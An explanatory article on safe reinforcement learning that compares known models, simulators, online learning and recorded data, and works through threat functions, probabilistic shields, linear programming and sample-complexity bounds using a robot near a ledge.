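# Safe reinforcement learning with and without a simulator: how many samples safety requires

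## Danger, policies and four ways of knowing an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a machine under a program's control) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds the condition that the agent must cause no harm, or no more than a stated amount. This condition is hard to meet because the agent learns partly by making mistakes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent exploring an Atari game risks little more than a low score, while a bad action in the real world may destroy the agent or trap it in a state it can't leave.

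One family of methods estimates how dangerous each action is before seeking any reward, then bars the agent from actions whose estimated danger exceeds a limit. The source of these estimates mostly determines how many observations the method needs and how much harm occurs along the way.

### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot carries crates across a raised platform with one open edge. Its *state* at each moment is the square it stands on, its heading and whether it holds a crate. In each state it chooses an *action*, such as stepping forward or turning. The floor is slippery, so the action doesn't fully determine the next state. A step forward might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise slide the robot one square toward the edge. The *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. The designer also sets a *reward*, such as one point per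 delivered crate.

A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing actions. It gives each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one run from a starting state, here one trip across the platform, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in it. This setup is a Markov decision process (MDP), where "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Where a task has no natural end, theorists multiply each later reward by another factor of γ, a number below 1. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, because it sets how far ahead rewards still matter.

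The ground below the ledge is an *unsafe state*. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) defines an error state as one where the agent's control ends with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. Some unsafe states are milder, such as a strip beside the edge that the designer might mark as off limits even though a robot that strays into it can drive out again.

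### Two measures of danger

Danger can be measured as a probability. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) defines the risk of a state, under a given policy, as the chance that a run starting there ends in an error state. Suppose the short route to the loading bay takes ten steps along the edge, each with a 1% chance of a fall. The robot gets through with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the danger of the route is about 9.6%.

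The other measure of danger is the expected total safety cost over an episode, where the designer assigns a safety cost to each state and action. If a fall has a safety cost of 1 and ends the episode, both measures give 9.6%, since the robot can fall only once.

The probability of entering an unsafe state and the expected cost can rank the safety of policies differently when the robot can leave an unsafe state and return. Suppose each step in the marked strip costs 1. Under policy A, the robot enters the strip on 1% of trips and stays for 20 steps. Under policy B, it enters on 10% of trips and leaves after one step. Policy A has the lower probability of entering the strip (0.01 against 0.1) but the higher expected cost per trip (0.2 against 0.1).

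The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one, a fact used in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). A cap of 0.05 on the expected count therefore caps the probability at 0.05. But a cap of 1 or more puts no limit on the probability, because the robot could spend one step in the strip on every trip. That helps explain why *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cumulative constraint as more lenient. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a suitable choice of cost can make the expected-sum limit imply the probability limit, though the two are still not equivalent. Discounting separates them further by making later failures count for less. With a factor of 0.95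 per step, a fall that is certain to happen at step 50 adds only about 0.08 to the discounted cost.

Both measures are also averages over many runs, so a policy that meets a 1% limit on falls may still let the robot fall in one run out of a hundred.

### The constrained problem

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. As Liu, Li and Yang (2026) write it in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, up to small differences of notation, the task is to choose the policy π that solves

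maximize E_π[ Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) ]  subject to  E_π[ Σₕ c(sₕ, aₕ) ] ≤ b.

The state and action at step h are sₕ and aₕ, and the sums run over the H steps of an episode. The function r gives the reward for a step and c gives its safety cost, each between 0 and 1. E_π is the average over all the episodes that policy π could produce, given the transition model, and b is the safety limit. For the robot, the goal is to find the policy that averages the most crates per trip among those whose average safety cost is at most b.

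A common way to solve it is to fold the cost into the reward: subtract λ times the safety cost from each reward and tune λ until the constraint holds. As Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019) observe in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, the guarantee of safety then hangs on finding the optimal λ. Their alternative is a danger-aware policy construction, which deals with safety before it looks at reward:

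1. Ignore the reward and find a baseline policy with low danger, ideally the lowest possible.
2. For each state and action, compute the danger of taking that action now and following the baseline afterwards. This quantity is the *threat function*.
3. Strike out every action whose threat exceeds a limit. In a state where no action survives, take the least dangerous one.
4. Seek the most reward using only the actions that remain.

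On a square beside the edge, a step forward might carry a threat of 0.01 and a turn inland 0.001. With a limit of 0.005, the robot turns inland, however many crates are ahead. The limit for a single action has to be tighter than the limit for the episode, because small risks add up over successive actions.

The threat function has to depend on the policy followed afterwards, because an action is not safe or unsafe by itself. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in how often they take it.

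The threat function does not depend on the reward, so the danger estimates still hold if the loading bay moves. However, the method may discard actions that the best policy would have used sparingly, and Maeda and colleagues do not claim to find the optimum of the CMDP.

### Four kinds of access

All of this assumes that someone can compute or estimate the threat function. Settings differ greatly in which queries the learner may make of the environment and in who is harmed by a bad answer.

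With a *known transition model*, the learner can look up any probability in the table, so it needs computing time but no samples. Calculating the outcome of a step off the edge harms nobody. Harm can occur later if the table is wrong about the real floor.

With a *simulator*, which theorists also call a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and receive a randomly drawn next state. It can place the robot one square from the edge and repeat the same step a thousand times. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, define a simulator partly by its "consequence-free" interactions. Maeda and colleagues think a good simulator matters most when accidents are rare and catastrophic, because a learner needs an immense number of samples to find out what causes them.

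A weaker version is the *local simulator*, which can restart only from states the learner has already visited (*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It is more practical because most simulators can support it by saving and reloading their state, whereas restarting from any chosen state is mainly used in theoretical work (*Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, 2023).

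In *online learning*, the agent has only its own trajectories. It picks a policy, runs it from the starting state and watches what happens. To find out how slippery the edge is, the robot has to drive there. On a real platform the robot, its owner and anyone standing below bear the harm of a bad sample. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, give two reasons why a learner may not be able to sample every state as often as it likes: some states are out of reach until the agent has a policy that leads there, and others are too unsafe to visit often. (Researchers frequently run online learning inside a simulator, in which case the restriction on questions is real and the harm is not.)

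With *recorded data*, the learner cannot query the environment. It receives a fixed set of past transitions produced by an earlier *behavior policy*, perhaps a human driver. Any harm in the log has already happened to whoever was on the platform at the time, and no new harm occurs until someone deploys the finished policy. But the log covers only what the behavior policy did, so if the driver never went near the edge, the data contain no direct evidence about it. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) explicitly assumes that its dataset contains violations as well as safe transitions. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles limited data by computing the worst-case probability of a violation over the range of transition models that fit the log. Its method still requires advance knowledge of which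 states are unsafe and which transitions are possible.

Samples are counted differently in these settings, which matters for any comparison. A simulator sample is usually one transition, while an online sample is often a whole episode, so a bound of 1,000 episodes with a horizon of 50 means 50,000 transitions.

### Two meanings of "offline"

In the planning literature, "offline" refers to when the computation happens. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) uses "offline planning" for working out a complete policy before the agent starts to operate, and "online planning" for choosing an action for the current situation and then planning again. In the learning literature, "offline" refers to how the data are collected. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use it to mean learning from a dataset collected once,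 with no further interaction during training. An older name for this, "batch reinforcement learning", is ambiguous because it can also refer to methods that keep gathering new data between batches, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns.

A single system can learn offline and plan online. The controller in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* learns from a fixed dataset but replans after every action. The terms "learning from recorded data" and "computed in advance" are clumsier than "offline" but unambiguous.

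### Samples, final safety and harm while learning

Papers on this subject measure three different things, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

*Sample complexity* is the number of samples an algorithm needs to learn a good final policy. For constrained problems, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues define it as the number needed to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose reward is within ε of the best permitted reward and which exceeds no safety limit by more than ε.

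*The safety of the final policy* depends on whether its expected cost may exceed the limit b by ε. Liu and colleagues call the requirement relaxed feasibility if it may and strict feasibility if it may not. Even a small ε can matter. If b allows falls on 1% of trips and ε is 0.05, a policy that falls on 6% of trips passes the relaxed test. Strict feasibility takes more samples, especially when even the safest policy has little room under the limit (the *Slater constant* measures that room).

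*Harm while learning* is the cost that builds up as the agent gathers its samples. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that many CMDP algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged and may violate the constraint before then. Papers measure this violation differently. Liu and colleagues add up each episode's expected cost minus the limit b, and count the total if it is positive. Suppose b is 0.1 and the robot's expected number of falls is 0.2 in each of its first 50 episodes and zero in each of the next 50. The violation is then zero, because the early excess of 5 is cancelled by the later saving of 5. A stricter measure, which Liu and colleagues credit to earlier work, adds up only the excesses and gives 5. Vignola and colleagues require every episode's policy to respect the limit, which the robot's policies fail to do in the first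 50 episodes. Even this requirement permits some harm, since a limit of 0.01 expected falls per episode allows ten expected falls over 1,000 episodes.

When a learner samples real trajectories, the number of samples puts an upper bound on the damage, because a robot can fall at most once per trajectory. With a simulator, damage no longer depends on the sample count. One learner could use ten million simulated samples without harming anyone, while another could wreck several robots in two hundred real trajectories, and both might finish with the same policy.

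### What theorems, experiments and records can establish

A theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has built, which no experiment can do. But it doesn't establish whether a particular warehouse meets those assumptions. Most of the sharp results that Chen and colleagues present are for finite tables of states and actions, with no generalization from one state to another. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on constraint violation throughout training and then test trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They state that their practical implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem and the robot tests are separate pieces of evidence.

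In simulation, researchers can count every violation and repeat a run under many random seeds. But how they use the simulator affects what their results show about learning in the real world. Vandergrift and colleagues object to treating a result as evidence about deployment when the agent ran many copies of the environment in parallel or reset itself to chosen states. They also show a learning curve on which the best saved policy looks good while the agent's actual performance deteriorates. This choice of metric matters more for safety, because reporting only the best policy leaves out the crashes that came before it.

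Tests on physical robots include the friction, wear and sensor faults that a simulator may get wrong, but they are usually few. If a robot completes 30 independent trips without a fall, its true fall rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trips without a fall.

Operating records of deployed systems can reach such numbers, and they count harm that actually happened, but they are poor evidence of what prevented harm. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning helicopter with a hard-coded override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. A crash-free record for such a helicopter might be due entirely to the override rather than to anything the agent learned.

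## Computing a danger-aware policy when the transition model is known

A designer who knows every transition probability can compute every danger before the robot moves. Maeda and colleagues' Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm does this by splitting the constrained problem into two ordinary MDPs. The reconnaissance problem covers the baseline and the threats, and the planning problem covers the search for reward.

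A version of the platform with only two lanes, a middle lane M and a lane L along the ledge, is small enough to solve by hand. The robot can go slow or fast. In M, going slow keeps the robot in M, while going fast makes it skid into L half the time. In L, going slow ends in a fall with probability 0.01 and otherwise returns the robot to M. Going fast in L ends in a fall with probability 0.10 and otherwise leaves the robot in L. A trip starts in M and lasts 100 steps, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of a fall per trip. The baseline policy is to go slow in both lanes.

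### The threat of each action

Let Dₕ(s, a) be the threat of action a in state s at step h, measured here as the probability of a fall before the trip ends, and let η be the baseline. Maeda and colleagues define the threat by a recursion, which for a known model reads

Dₕ(s, a) = p(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · Σ_a′ η(a′ | s′) · Dₕ₊₁(s′, a′).

Here p(s, a) is the probability that the action causes a fall at once, P is the transition model, and s′ runs over the states in which the robot is still on the platform. The threat is therefore the chance of falling now plus the chance of surviving now and falling later. After the last step the threat is zero, so the computation starts there and works backward. (If the designer limits an expected safety cost instead of a probability, p becomes the immediate cost and a discount factor β multiplies the second term. In the accident version, the chance of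 surviving the step does the job of β.)

On the last step, only the immediate risk counts. One step earlier, going fast in M has a threat of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, because half the time the baseline must then take a slow step in L. Going fast in L has a threat of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109. These values are the same at all earlier steps, because a robot that returns to M and stays slow remains safe.

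| State and action | Threat on the last step | Threat on any earlier step |
|---|---|---|
| M, slow | 0 | 0 |
| M, fast | 0 | 0.005 |
| L, slow | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| L, fast | 0.10 | 0.109 |

Without the look-ahead, we would check only the next step and miss the danger of going fast in M, because nobody falls directly from M.

### Secure actions and the fallback

Maeda and colleagues call an action *secure* if its threat is at most x at every step of the trip. With x = 0.01, both speeds are secure in M, but only slow is secure in L. With x = 0.005, L has no secure action, so the agent falls back on slow, the less dangerous speed. A looser version of the fallback lets the agent use any mixture of actions whose average threat is no higher than the baseline's.

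The baseline does not have to be the safest policy available, but a safer baseline has lower threats and so leaves more actions secure. The reconnaissance problem is therefore to find the policy with the least threat. In the two-lane example, always going slow already has the least threat in both lanes.

The remaining problem is an ordinary search for reward in an MDP with some actions missing. Maeda and colleagues also remove the insecure states, because the agent has no decision to make there, and replace each excursion into them with a single jump to the next secure state. With x = 0.005, for example, a fast step in M becomes a jump that ends in M with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 and in a fall with probability 0.005.

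### Why the limit shrinks with the horizon

It would be natural to use the designer's 1% as the limit for each action. Consider the policy "fast in M, slow in L". Its two actions have threats of 0.005 and 0.01, so it passes. To find out how often it falls, let uₖ be the probability that a robot in M survives the next k steps. Half the time it stays in M with k − 1 steps to go. The other half it enters L, survives a slow step there with probability 0.99 and is back in M with k − 2 steps to go:

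uₖ = 0.5 · uₖ₋₁ + 0.495 · uₖ₋₂, with u₀ = u₁ = 1.

This gives u₁₀₀ ≈ 0.717, so the robot falls on about 28% of trips, even though none of its actions has a threat above 0.01.

The threat of a fast step, 0.005, is calculated as if the robot goes slow afterwards, but this robot goes fast again at the next opportunity. Over a 100-step trip, it takes about 57 fast steps in M that can still lead to a fall. Each adds 0.005 to the total, which accounts for the 28%.

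The general proof compares the new policy with the baseline one step at a time. At each step, the new policy may pick an action the baseline would not have picked. If the state has secure actions, the switch adds at most x to the danger, because no secure action has a threat above x. If it has none, the fallback adds nothing, because it is no worse than the baseline. Over H steps the additions come to at most H · x, so a limit of

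x = b / H

keeps the whole trip within the overall limit b. (In the paper's own letters this is c divided by T.) With a discount factor β the divisor is 1 + β + β² + … + β^(H−1), which is somewhat smaller than H. For β = 0.99 and 100 steps it is about 63.

With b = 0.01 and H = 100, the limit for a single action is 0.0001. Going fast in M, at 0.005, is fifty times that limit, so the robot stays slow in M, never enters L and never falls.

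Maeda and colleagues point out that their bound is tight, meaning some environment and policy reach it exactly. Replacing H with a smaller number therefore requires more information about the task or the policy. The full version of the bound multiplies each step's contribution by how far the new policy's action probabilities differ from the baseline's. If the agent follows the baseline with probability at least 0.9 at every step, the total is at most x + 99 × 0.1 × x, or 10.9x instead of 100x.

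The guarantee also requires the baseline's own danger from the starting state to be at most b/H. If a trip started in L, always going slow would have a danger of exactly 1%, which meets the designer's limit but is a hundred times too high for the theorem to apply.

### From simulated paths to exact sums

Maeda and colleagues call their method simulator-based. In their experiments, they estimated threats by simulating 10,000 short paths from each of 100,000 starting states and fitting a neural network to the outcomes. Sampling is a poor way to find small threats. If the true threat from some state is 0.0001, the limit in the example, then 10,000 paths produce one crash on average, and none with probability 37%. The later version of the method, in *Reconnaissance for Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2021), therefore uses a simulator that can sample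 rare, dangerous events preferentially.

A known model removes the problem, because a rare outcome enters the sum with its exact weight. Each stage of the algorithm then has an exact counterpart:

1. To find the least dangerous baseline, run the recursion with a minimum over the next action in place of the average under η. The simulator version needs reinforcement learning for this, or a baseline chosen by hand.
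2. To compute the threats of a given baseline, run the recursion as written. This replaces the simulated paths and the neural network.
3. To find the secure actions, compare each threat with b/H. This was never a sampling step, but now the numbers on the left of the comparison have no sampling error.
4. To find the best reward among secure actions, run the same kind of backward recursion on the reward. Maeda and colleagues used a deep reinforcement learning method here.

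For a platform with 10,000 states, 4 actions, 10 possible next states per action and 100 steps, one backward pass takes about 40 million multiplications, which a laptop can easily handle.

For a new reward, the designer repeats only the fourth stage. The guarantee covers every policy that uses only secure actions and the fallback, even one that performs the task badly. If the table is right, an agent could therefore learn the fourth stage by trial and error on the real platform and stay within the limit throughout.

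Maeda and colleagues contrast the threat method with methods based on Lyapunov functions, which also build a set of safe policies around a baseline. The Lyapunov methods repeat the safety computation every time the policy changes, whereas the threat method evaluates one baseline once.

### The exact solution

For a known model, the best permitted policy, which the threat method may miss, can be found by linear programming. This means maximizing a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The variables here are *occupancy measures*. For each step, state and action, qₕ(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The problem is to

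maximize Σₕ Σ_{s,a} qₕ(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to

- Σₐ q₁(s, a) = 1 if s is the starting state, and 0 otherwise;
- Σₐ qₕ₊₁(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) · qₕ(s, a) for every state s′ and every step h before the last;
- Σₕ Σ_{s,a} qₕ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ b;
- qₕ(s, a) ≥ 0.

The first two lines make the probabilities start in the right place and change from step to step according to the transition model. The third is the safety limit. If c(s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s causes a fall, the sum is the probability of a fall during the trip, since the robot can fall only once. Dividing qₕ(s, a) by its sum over all actions gives the probability with which the policy should choose a in state s at step h. If no policy meets the limit, the program has no solution.

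Now suppose the robot earns one point for every fast step. One optimal solution is to go fast in M on the first two steps, go fast there with probability of about 67% on the third, and stay slow until the last step, when a fast step in M is free because no time remains to fall. In L the robot always goes slow. This policy earns 2.99 points on average and falls on exactly 1% of trips. The threat method, with its limit of 0.0001, earns nothing. (It would earn one point if it let the permitted set change from step to step, because the last fast step has no threat.)

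Other CMDPs can also require a random choice like the coin toss on the third step. In an unconstrained MDP, the Bellman equation finds an optimal policy by picking the best action in each state separately. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues note that this approach cannot characterize the optimal policy of a CMDP. How much risk the robot may take in one place depends on how much it takes elsewhere. The usual method of subtracting λ times the safety cost from the reward doesn't single out the optimal policy either. In the two-lane example, with λ just below 199, the best policy goes fast in M on almost every step and falls on about 28% of trips. With λ just above 199, it goes fast only on the last step and never falls. At exactly 199 all these policies tie, so the penalty doesn't favor one that falls on 1% of trips.

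So the linear program is better on reward, and the difference can be large. But a new reward means solving the whole program again, and the safety guarantee does not cover later changes to the policy it returns. The program for the two lanes has only 400 variables, but the number grows with states × actions × steps. OpenAI has found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the inputs have. This solves what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls one of the two big open problems in optimization.

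### Probabilistic shields

Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of programs and machines, developed a similar construction called a *shield*, which blocks or replaces actions that are too dangerous before they reach the environment. The original shields allowed no chance of harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended them to environments with random outcomes, where often no policy is perfectly safe. Designers traditionally compute such a shield from a known model, but the method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) estimates the probabilities while the agent explores.

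Jansen and colleagues compute for each action the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any later policy can achieve. This is a threat function whose baseline is always the safest policy. The difference lies in the test. Maeda and colleagues compare each threat with a fixed number, while Jansen and colleagues compare it with the threat of the best action in the same state. Their shield, with a setting δ between 0 and 1, allows action a if

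δ · threat(a) ≤ lowest threat in this state.

The shield allows only the safest actions at δ = 1 and every action at δ = 0. Because the test is relative, it always allows at least one action, but it produces odd results when the lowest available threat differs a lot between states. In M the lowest threat is zero, so any δ above zero blocks going fast, which has a threat of 0.005. In L the lowest threat is 0.01, so a shield with δ = 0.05 lets the robot go fast at a threat of 0.109, more than twenty times the threat it blocks in M.

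*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses a difference instead of a ratio, and counts only harm within a fixed number of steps. It blocks an action if the chance of staying safe after taking it is lower than the best achievable chance by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, the rule sensibly blocks going fast in L. In M it allows going fast because the difference is only 0.005, and the robot again falls on 28% of trips.

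Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this kind of failure is general. Shields that test each action separately against such a threshold do not guarantee any limit on the overall probability of harm. They also prove the stronger result that, for any permitted probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

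In essence, their example uses a coin flip to send the agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always dies. If the agent chooses the fatal action in the first room, the shield has no evidence of what the policy would have done in the second, because it observes only this one run. If it blocks the action, it may interfere with a safe policy. If it allows the action here and, by the same reasoning, in the second room, it lets through the policy that always dies.

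Heck and colleagues then try shields that track accumulated risk. Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible on every path not taken. At each step it adds the extra danger of the chosen action, multiplied by the probability of the path so far, and it intervenes when the sum exceeds the allowance. In the two-lane example the allowance is 0.01, and the first fast step in M adds 0.005. Each fast step has two equally likely outcomes, so it halves the probability of the robot's path, and later fast steps add at most 0.0025, 0.00125 and so on. The sum never exceeds 0.01, so the shield never intervenes, and the robot falls on 28% of its 100-step trips. This does not contradict the weaker property that Heck and colleagues prove for the optimistic shield, that the agent's choices on any single path are compatible with some safe policy.

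The *pessimistic shield* makes the opposite assumption, that the policy would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere, and permits risk only after the policy has shown enough caution. It does guarantee the overall limit. But the shields of Heck and colleagues cover runs with no set end, and on an endless trip the worst policy is certain to fall eventually, however long the robot has gone slow in M. Slow steps there therefore don't count as caution, and this shield never permits a fast one. In their experiments too, pessimistic shields allowed the same actions as classical ones.

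Heck and colleagues build a shield that falls between these two and fixes in advance where the agent may take risks. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a list of situations, each a full history plus a proposed choice, and adds one to the allowed set only if the worst policy the enlarged set permits still meets the limit. In the two-room example, it would allow the fatal action in whichever room came first on the list and block it in the other. On the platform, a suitable list would let the shield allow the linear program's initial run of fast steps. The list can come from a log or grow as the agent acts, but the shield may change only between episodes, because updating it mid-episode can let unsafe policies through. However, a permissive shield can need a very large list.

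The limit of b/H looks crude next to these, but it requires no memory of the path, takes one comparison per action, and guarantees that the overall limit is met. However, it rules out most of what a more careful account of risk would allow.

### What a known model leaves unsolved

The first difficulty is the number of states. The recursion visits every one, and each object that can move multiplies the total by the number of positions it can take. A robot on 100 squares has 100 positions. With eight carts that can each occupy any of the same squares, there are 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, combinations, too many to list in a table.

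Jansen and colleagues make the danger computation smaller by leaving out whatever matters only to the reward. Suppose 40 crates are waiting on the platform and the robot earns a point for each one it collects. The reward depends on which crates remain, and there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possibilities. If the crates don't affect whether the robot falls, the danger computation can ignore them. In Jansen and colleagues' experiments, the part of the model relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. Any method that computes danger separately, including the threat method, can use this reduction. The linear program can't, because reward and safety share the same variables.

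Maeda and colleagues compute the threat from each moving object as though it were the only one present, then add the results. The probability of hitting at least one object is never more than the sum of the probabilities of hitting each, so the total never underestimates the threat. With the eight carts, each calculation involves one robot and one cart, or 10,000 combinations, and if the carts all behave alike, one calculation is enough for all of them. The proof requires the carts to move independently of one another, given the robot's own state. It also requires a baseline that ignores where the carts are. Such a baseline cannot dodge, so its threats are higher than those of a baseline that can, and fewer actions count as secure. The experiments used a baseline of this kind, a vehicle that mostly held its course and sometimes turned at random. Maeda and colleagues say that it was not necessarily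 safe, so the theorem's guarantee did not automatically apply to the policies they tested.

The second difficulty is that the guaranteed limit is too cautious. For "fast in M, slow in L" to pass, b/100 would have to be at least 0.005, so the designer would have to accept a 50% chance of falling, even though the policy's actual chance is 28%. The gap widens on longer trips. Because the robot keeps cycling between the lanes, b would have to be 5 on a 1,000-step trip, but a probability can't exceed 1.

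The requirement on the baseline is even stricter. If even slow driving in M carried a small risk on each step, the baseline's danger over a trip would be roughly H times that risk, and the theorem requires this danger to be at most b/H. The risk per step could then be no more than about b/H², which is one in a million for a 1% limit and 100 steps. Confirming such a low risk on a real floor, at the usual 95% confidence, would take about three million slow steps without a fall.

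## Sample bounds with a simulator

A designer who lacks the transition table can estimate it with a simulator and then plan much as before. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues begin with three steps, and so do Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*:

1. Query every pair of a state and an action n times. With S states and A actions, this takes S · A · n samples.
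2. Estimate each transition probability by the share of the n samples that ended in that next state. If 11 out of 1,000 slow steps in lane L end in a fall, the estimate is 1.1%. The resulting table is the *empirical model*.
3. Solve the constrained problem in the empirical model.

The theorems are about how large n has to be when the goal is the best policy of the CMDP. The threat method can also run on an estimated table, but checking its small limits takes many samples. Estimating a one-step threat of about 0.0001 to within 10% at 95% confidence takes nearly four million samples of a single action.

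### When the estimated problem has no solution

The third step can fail for a constrained learner, because there may be no policy that meets the limit in the empirical model even though some policy meets it in reality. An unconstrained learner can always solve its empirical model, because some policy always has the highest reward.

Suppose a trip starts in L and the limit on falls is 1%. Always going slow has a danger of exactly 1%, so the true problem has a solution. But if the samples give an estimate of 1.1% for the risk of a slow step, every policy appears to break the limit. With 1,000 samples of the slow step, the estimate is above 1% about 42% of the time. With 100,000 samples, this still happens 49% of the time, because more data make the error smaller but no less likely to be an overestimate.

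HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues deal with this using an optimistic algorithm. It puts a confidence interval around each estimated transition probability and considers every model whose probabilities all lie within their intervals. It then chooses the policy and model that together give the most reward within the safety limit. To do this, it solves an extended linear program, in which the transition probabilities can vary along with the policy. With high probability, the set of models includes the true one, in which some policy meets the limit, so the program has a solution.

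Optimism is an odd principle for safety because it lets the search assume the lowest fall rate compatible with the samples. If they are compatible with any rate from 0.6% to 2%, the search can assume 0.6%. The true fall rate of the policy it returns may therefore exceed the limit, and HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues guarantee only that the excess is at most ε.

Vaswani and colleagues leave the empirical model unchanged and shift the limit from b to b′. (They write the safety condition as a second reward that must stay above b, so their signs are opposite to those here.) For relaxed feasibility, they set b′ above b by 3ε/8, which is enough for the best policy in the true model to meet the limit in the empirical model. For strict feasibility, they set b′ slightly below b. A policy that meets this tighter limit in the empirical model then meets b in the true model, as long as the estimation error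 is smaller than the gap between b′ and b.

### The primal-dual solver

To solve the shifted problem, Vaswani and colleagues use a *primal-dual* method, which subtracts λ times the safety cost from the reward. It starts with λ = 0 and repeats two steps. First it finds the best policy for the current λ by solving an ordinary MDP without constraints. Then it compares that policy's cost in the empirical model with b′, raising λ if the cost is above b′ and lowering λ if it is below. The output is a mixture of all the policies found. At the start of a run, the agent draws one of them at random and follows it to the end.

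The mixture avoids the problem with using a single λ. In the two-lane example, the solver's λ would hover around the tipping point of 199, producing both a reckless policy, which falls on 28% of trips, and a policy that never falls. A mixture that uses the reckless policy on about 3.5% of trips falls on 1% of trips overall and earns 2.99 points on average, the same as the linear program's solution.

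However, the mixture is safe only on average over the draws. If the warehouse draws a policy only once, when it installs the robot, there is a 3.5% chance that the robot falls on more than a quarter of its trips. A designer who wants to avoid this risk has to redraw the policy for every trip or look for a single policy that meets the limit by itself.

The choice of solver also affects the number of samples. The proof by HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues requires the empirical model to be accurate for every possible policy at once. In effect, the learner must estimate all S · S · A transition probabilities well, and the sample count grows with S². Vaswani and colleagues need accurate values only for a few fixed policies and the policies the solver can produce. They limit the solver's possible outputs by rounding λ to a grid, and they add a tiny random amount to each reward so that the best action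 in each state is clearly better than the second best. The sample count then grows with S instead of S².

### The price of strict feasibility

For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues prove that a total number of samples on the order of

S · A / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

is enough. Here 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, and ε is both the permitted loss of discounted reward and the permitted excess of discounted cost. The expression leaves out constant factors and logarithms, including a factor of log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance that the whole procedure fails. The best possible rate for an MDP with no constraint at all is the same. If small violations are acceptable, then, a safety limit adds little or nothing to the number of samples.

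For strict feasibility the count rises to

S · A / ((1 − γ)⁵ · ε² · ζ²).

Here ζ is the Slater constant, the gap between the limit b and the cost of the safest policy. The strict requirement multiplies the number of samples by 1/((1 − γ)² · ζ²). With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 1, this factor is 1/(0.01 × 1) = 100.

This factor depends on ζ(1 − γ), the room under the limit as a share of the largest possible discounted cost, which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 for γ = 0.9. If the share is one tenth, strictness multiplies the sample bound by 100, and if it is one hundredth, by 10,000. If the share is one, strictness leaves the bound unchanged.

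Why should a narrow feasible region require more samples? The learner must aim below the limit by some margin Δ to allow for estimation errors, and a margin costs reward. One way to lower the cost of the best policy by Δ is to mix in the safest policy with a weight of Δ/ζ. The less room the safest policy has, the more of it the mixture needs. Each unit of weight gives up at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the total loss is at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep the loss below ε, the margin can be at most

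Δ = ε · (1 − γ) · ζ,

and the estimation error has to be smaller still. With γ = 0.9, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the margin is 0.01. The learner must know the safety cost ten times more precisely than under relaxed feasibility, and ten times the precision takes a hundred times the samples.

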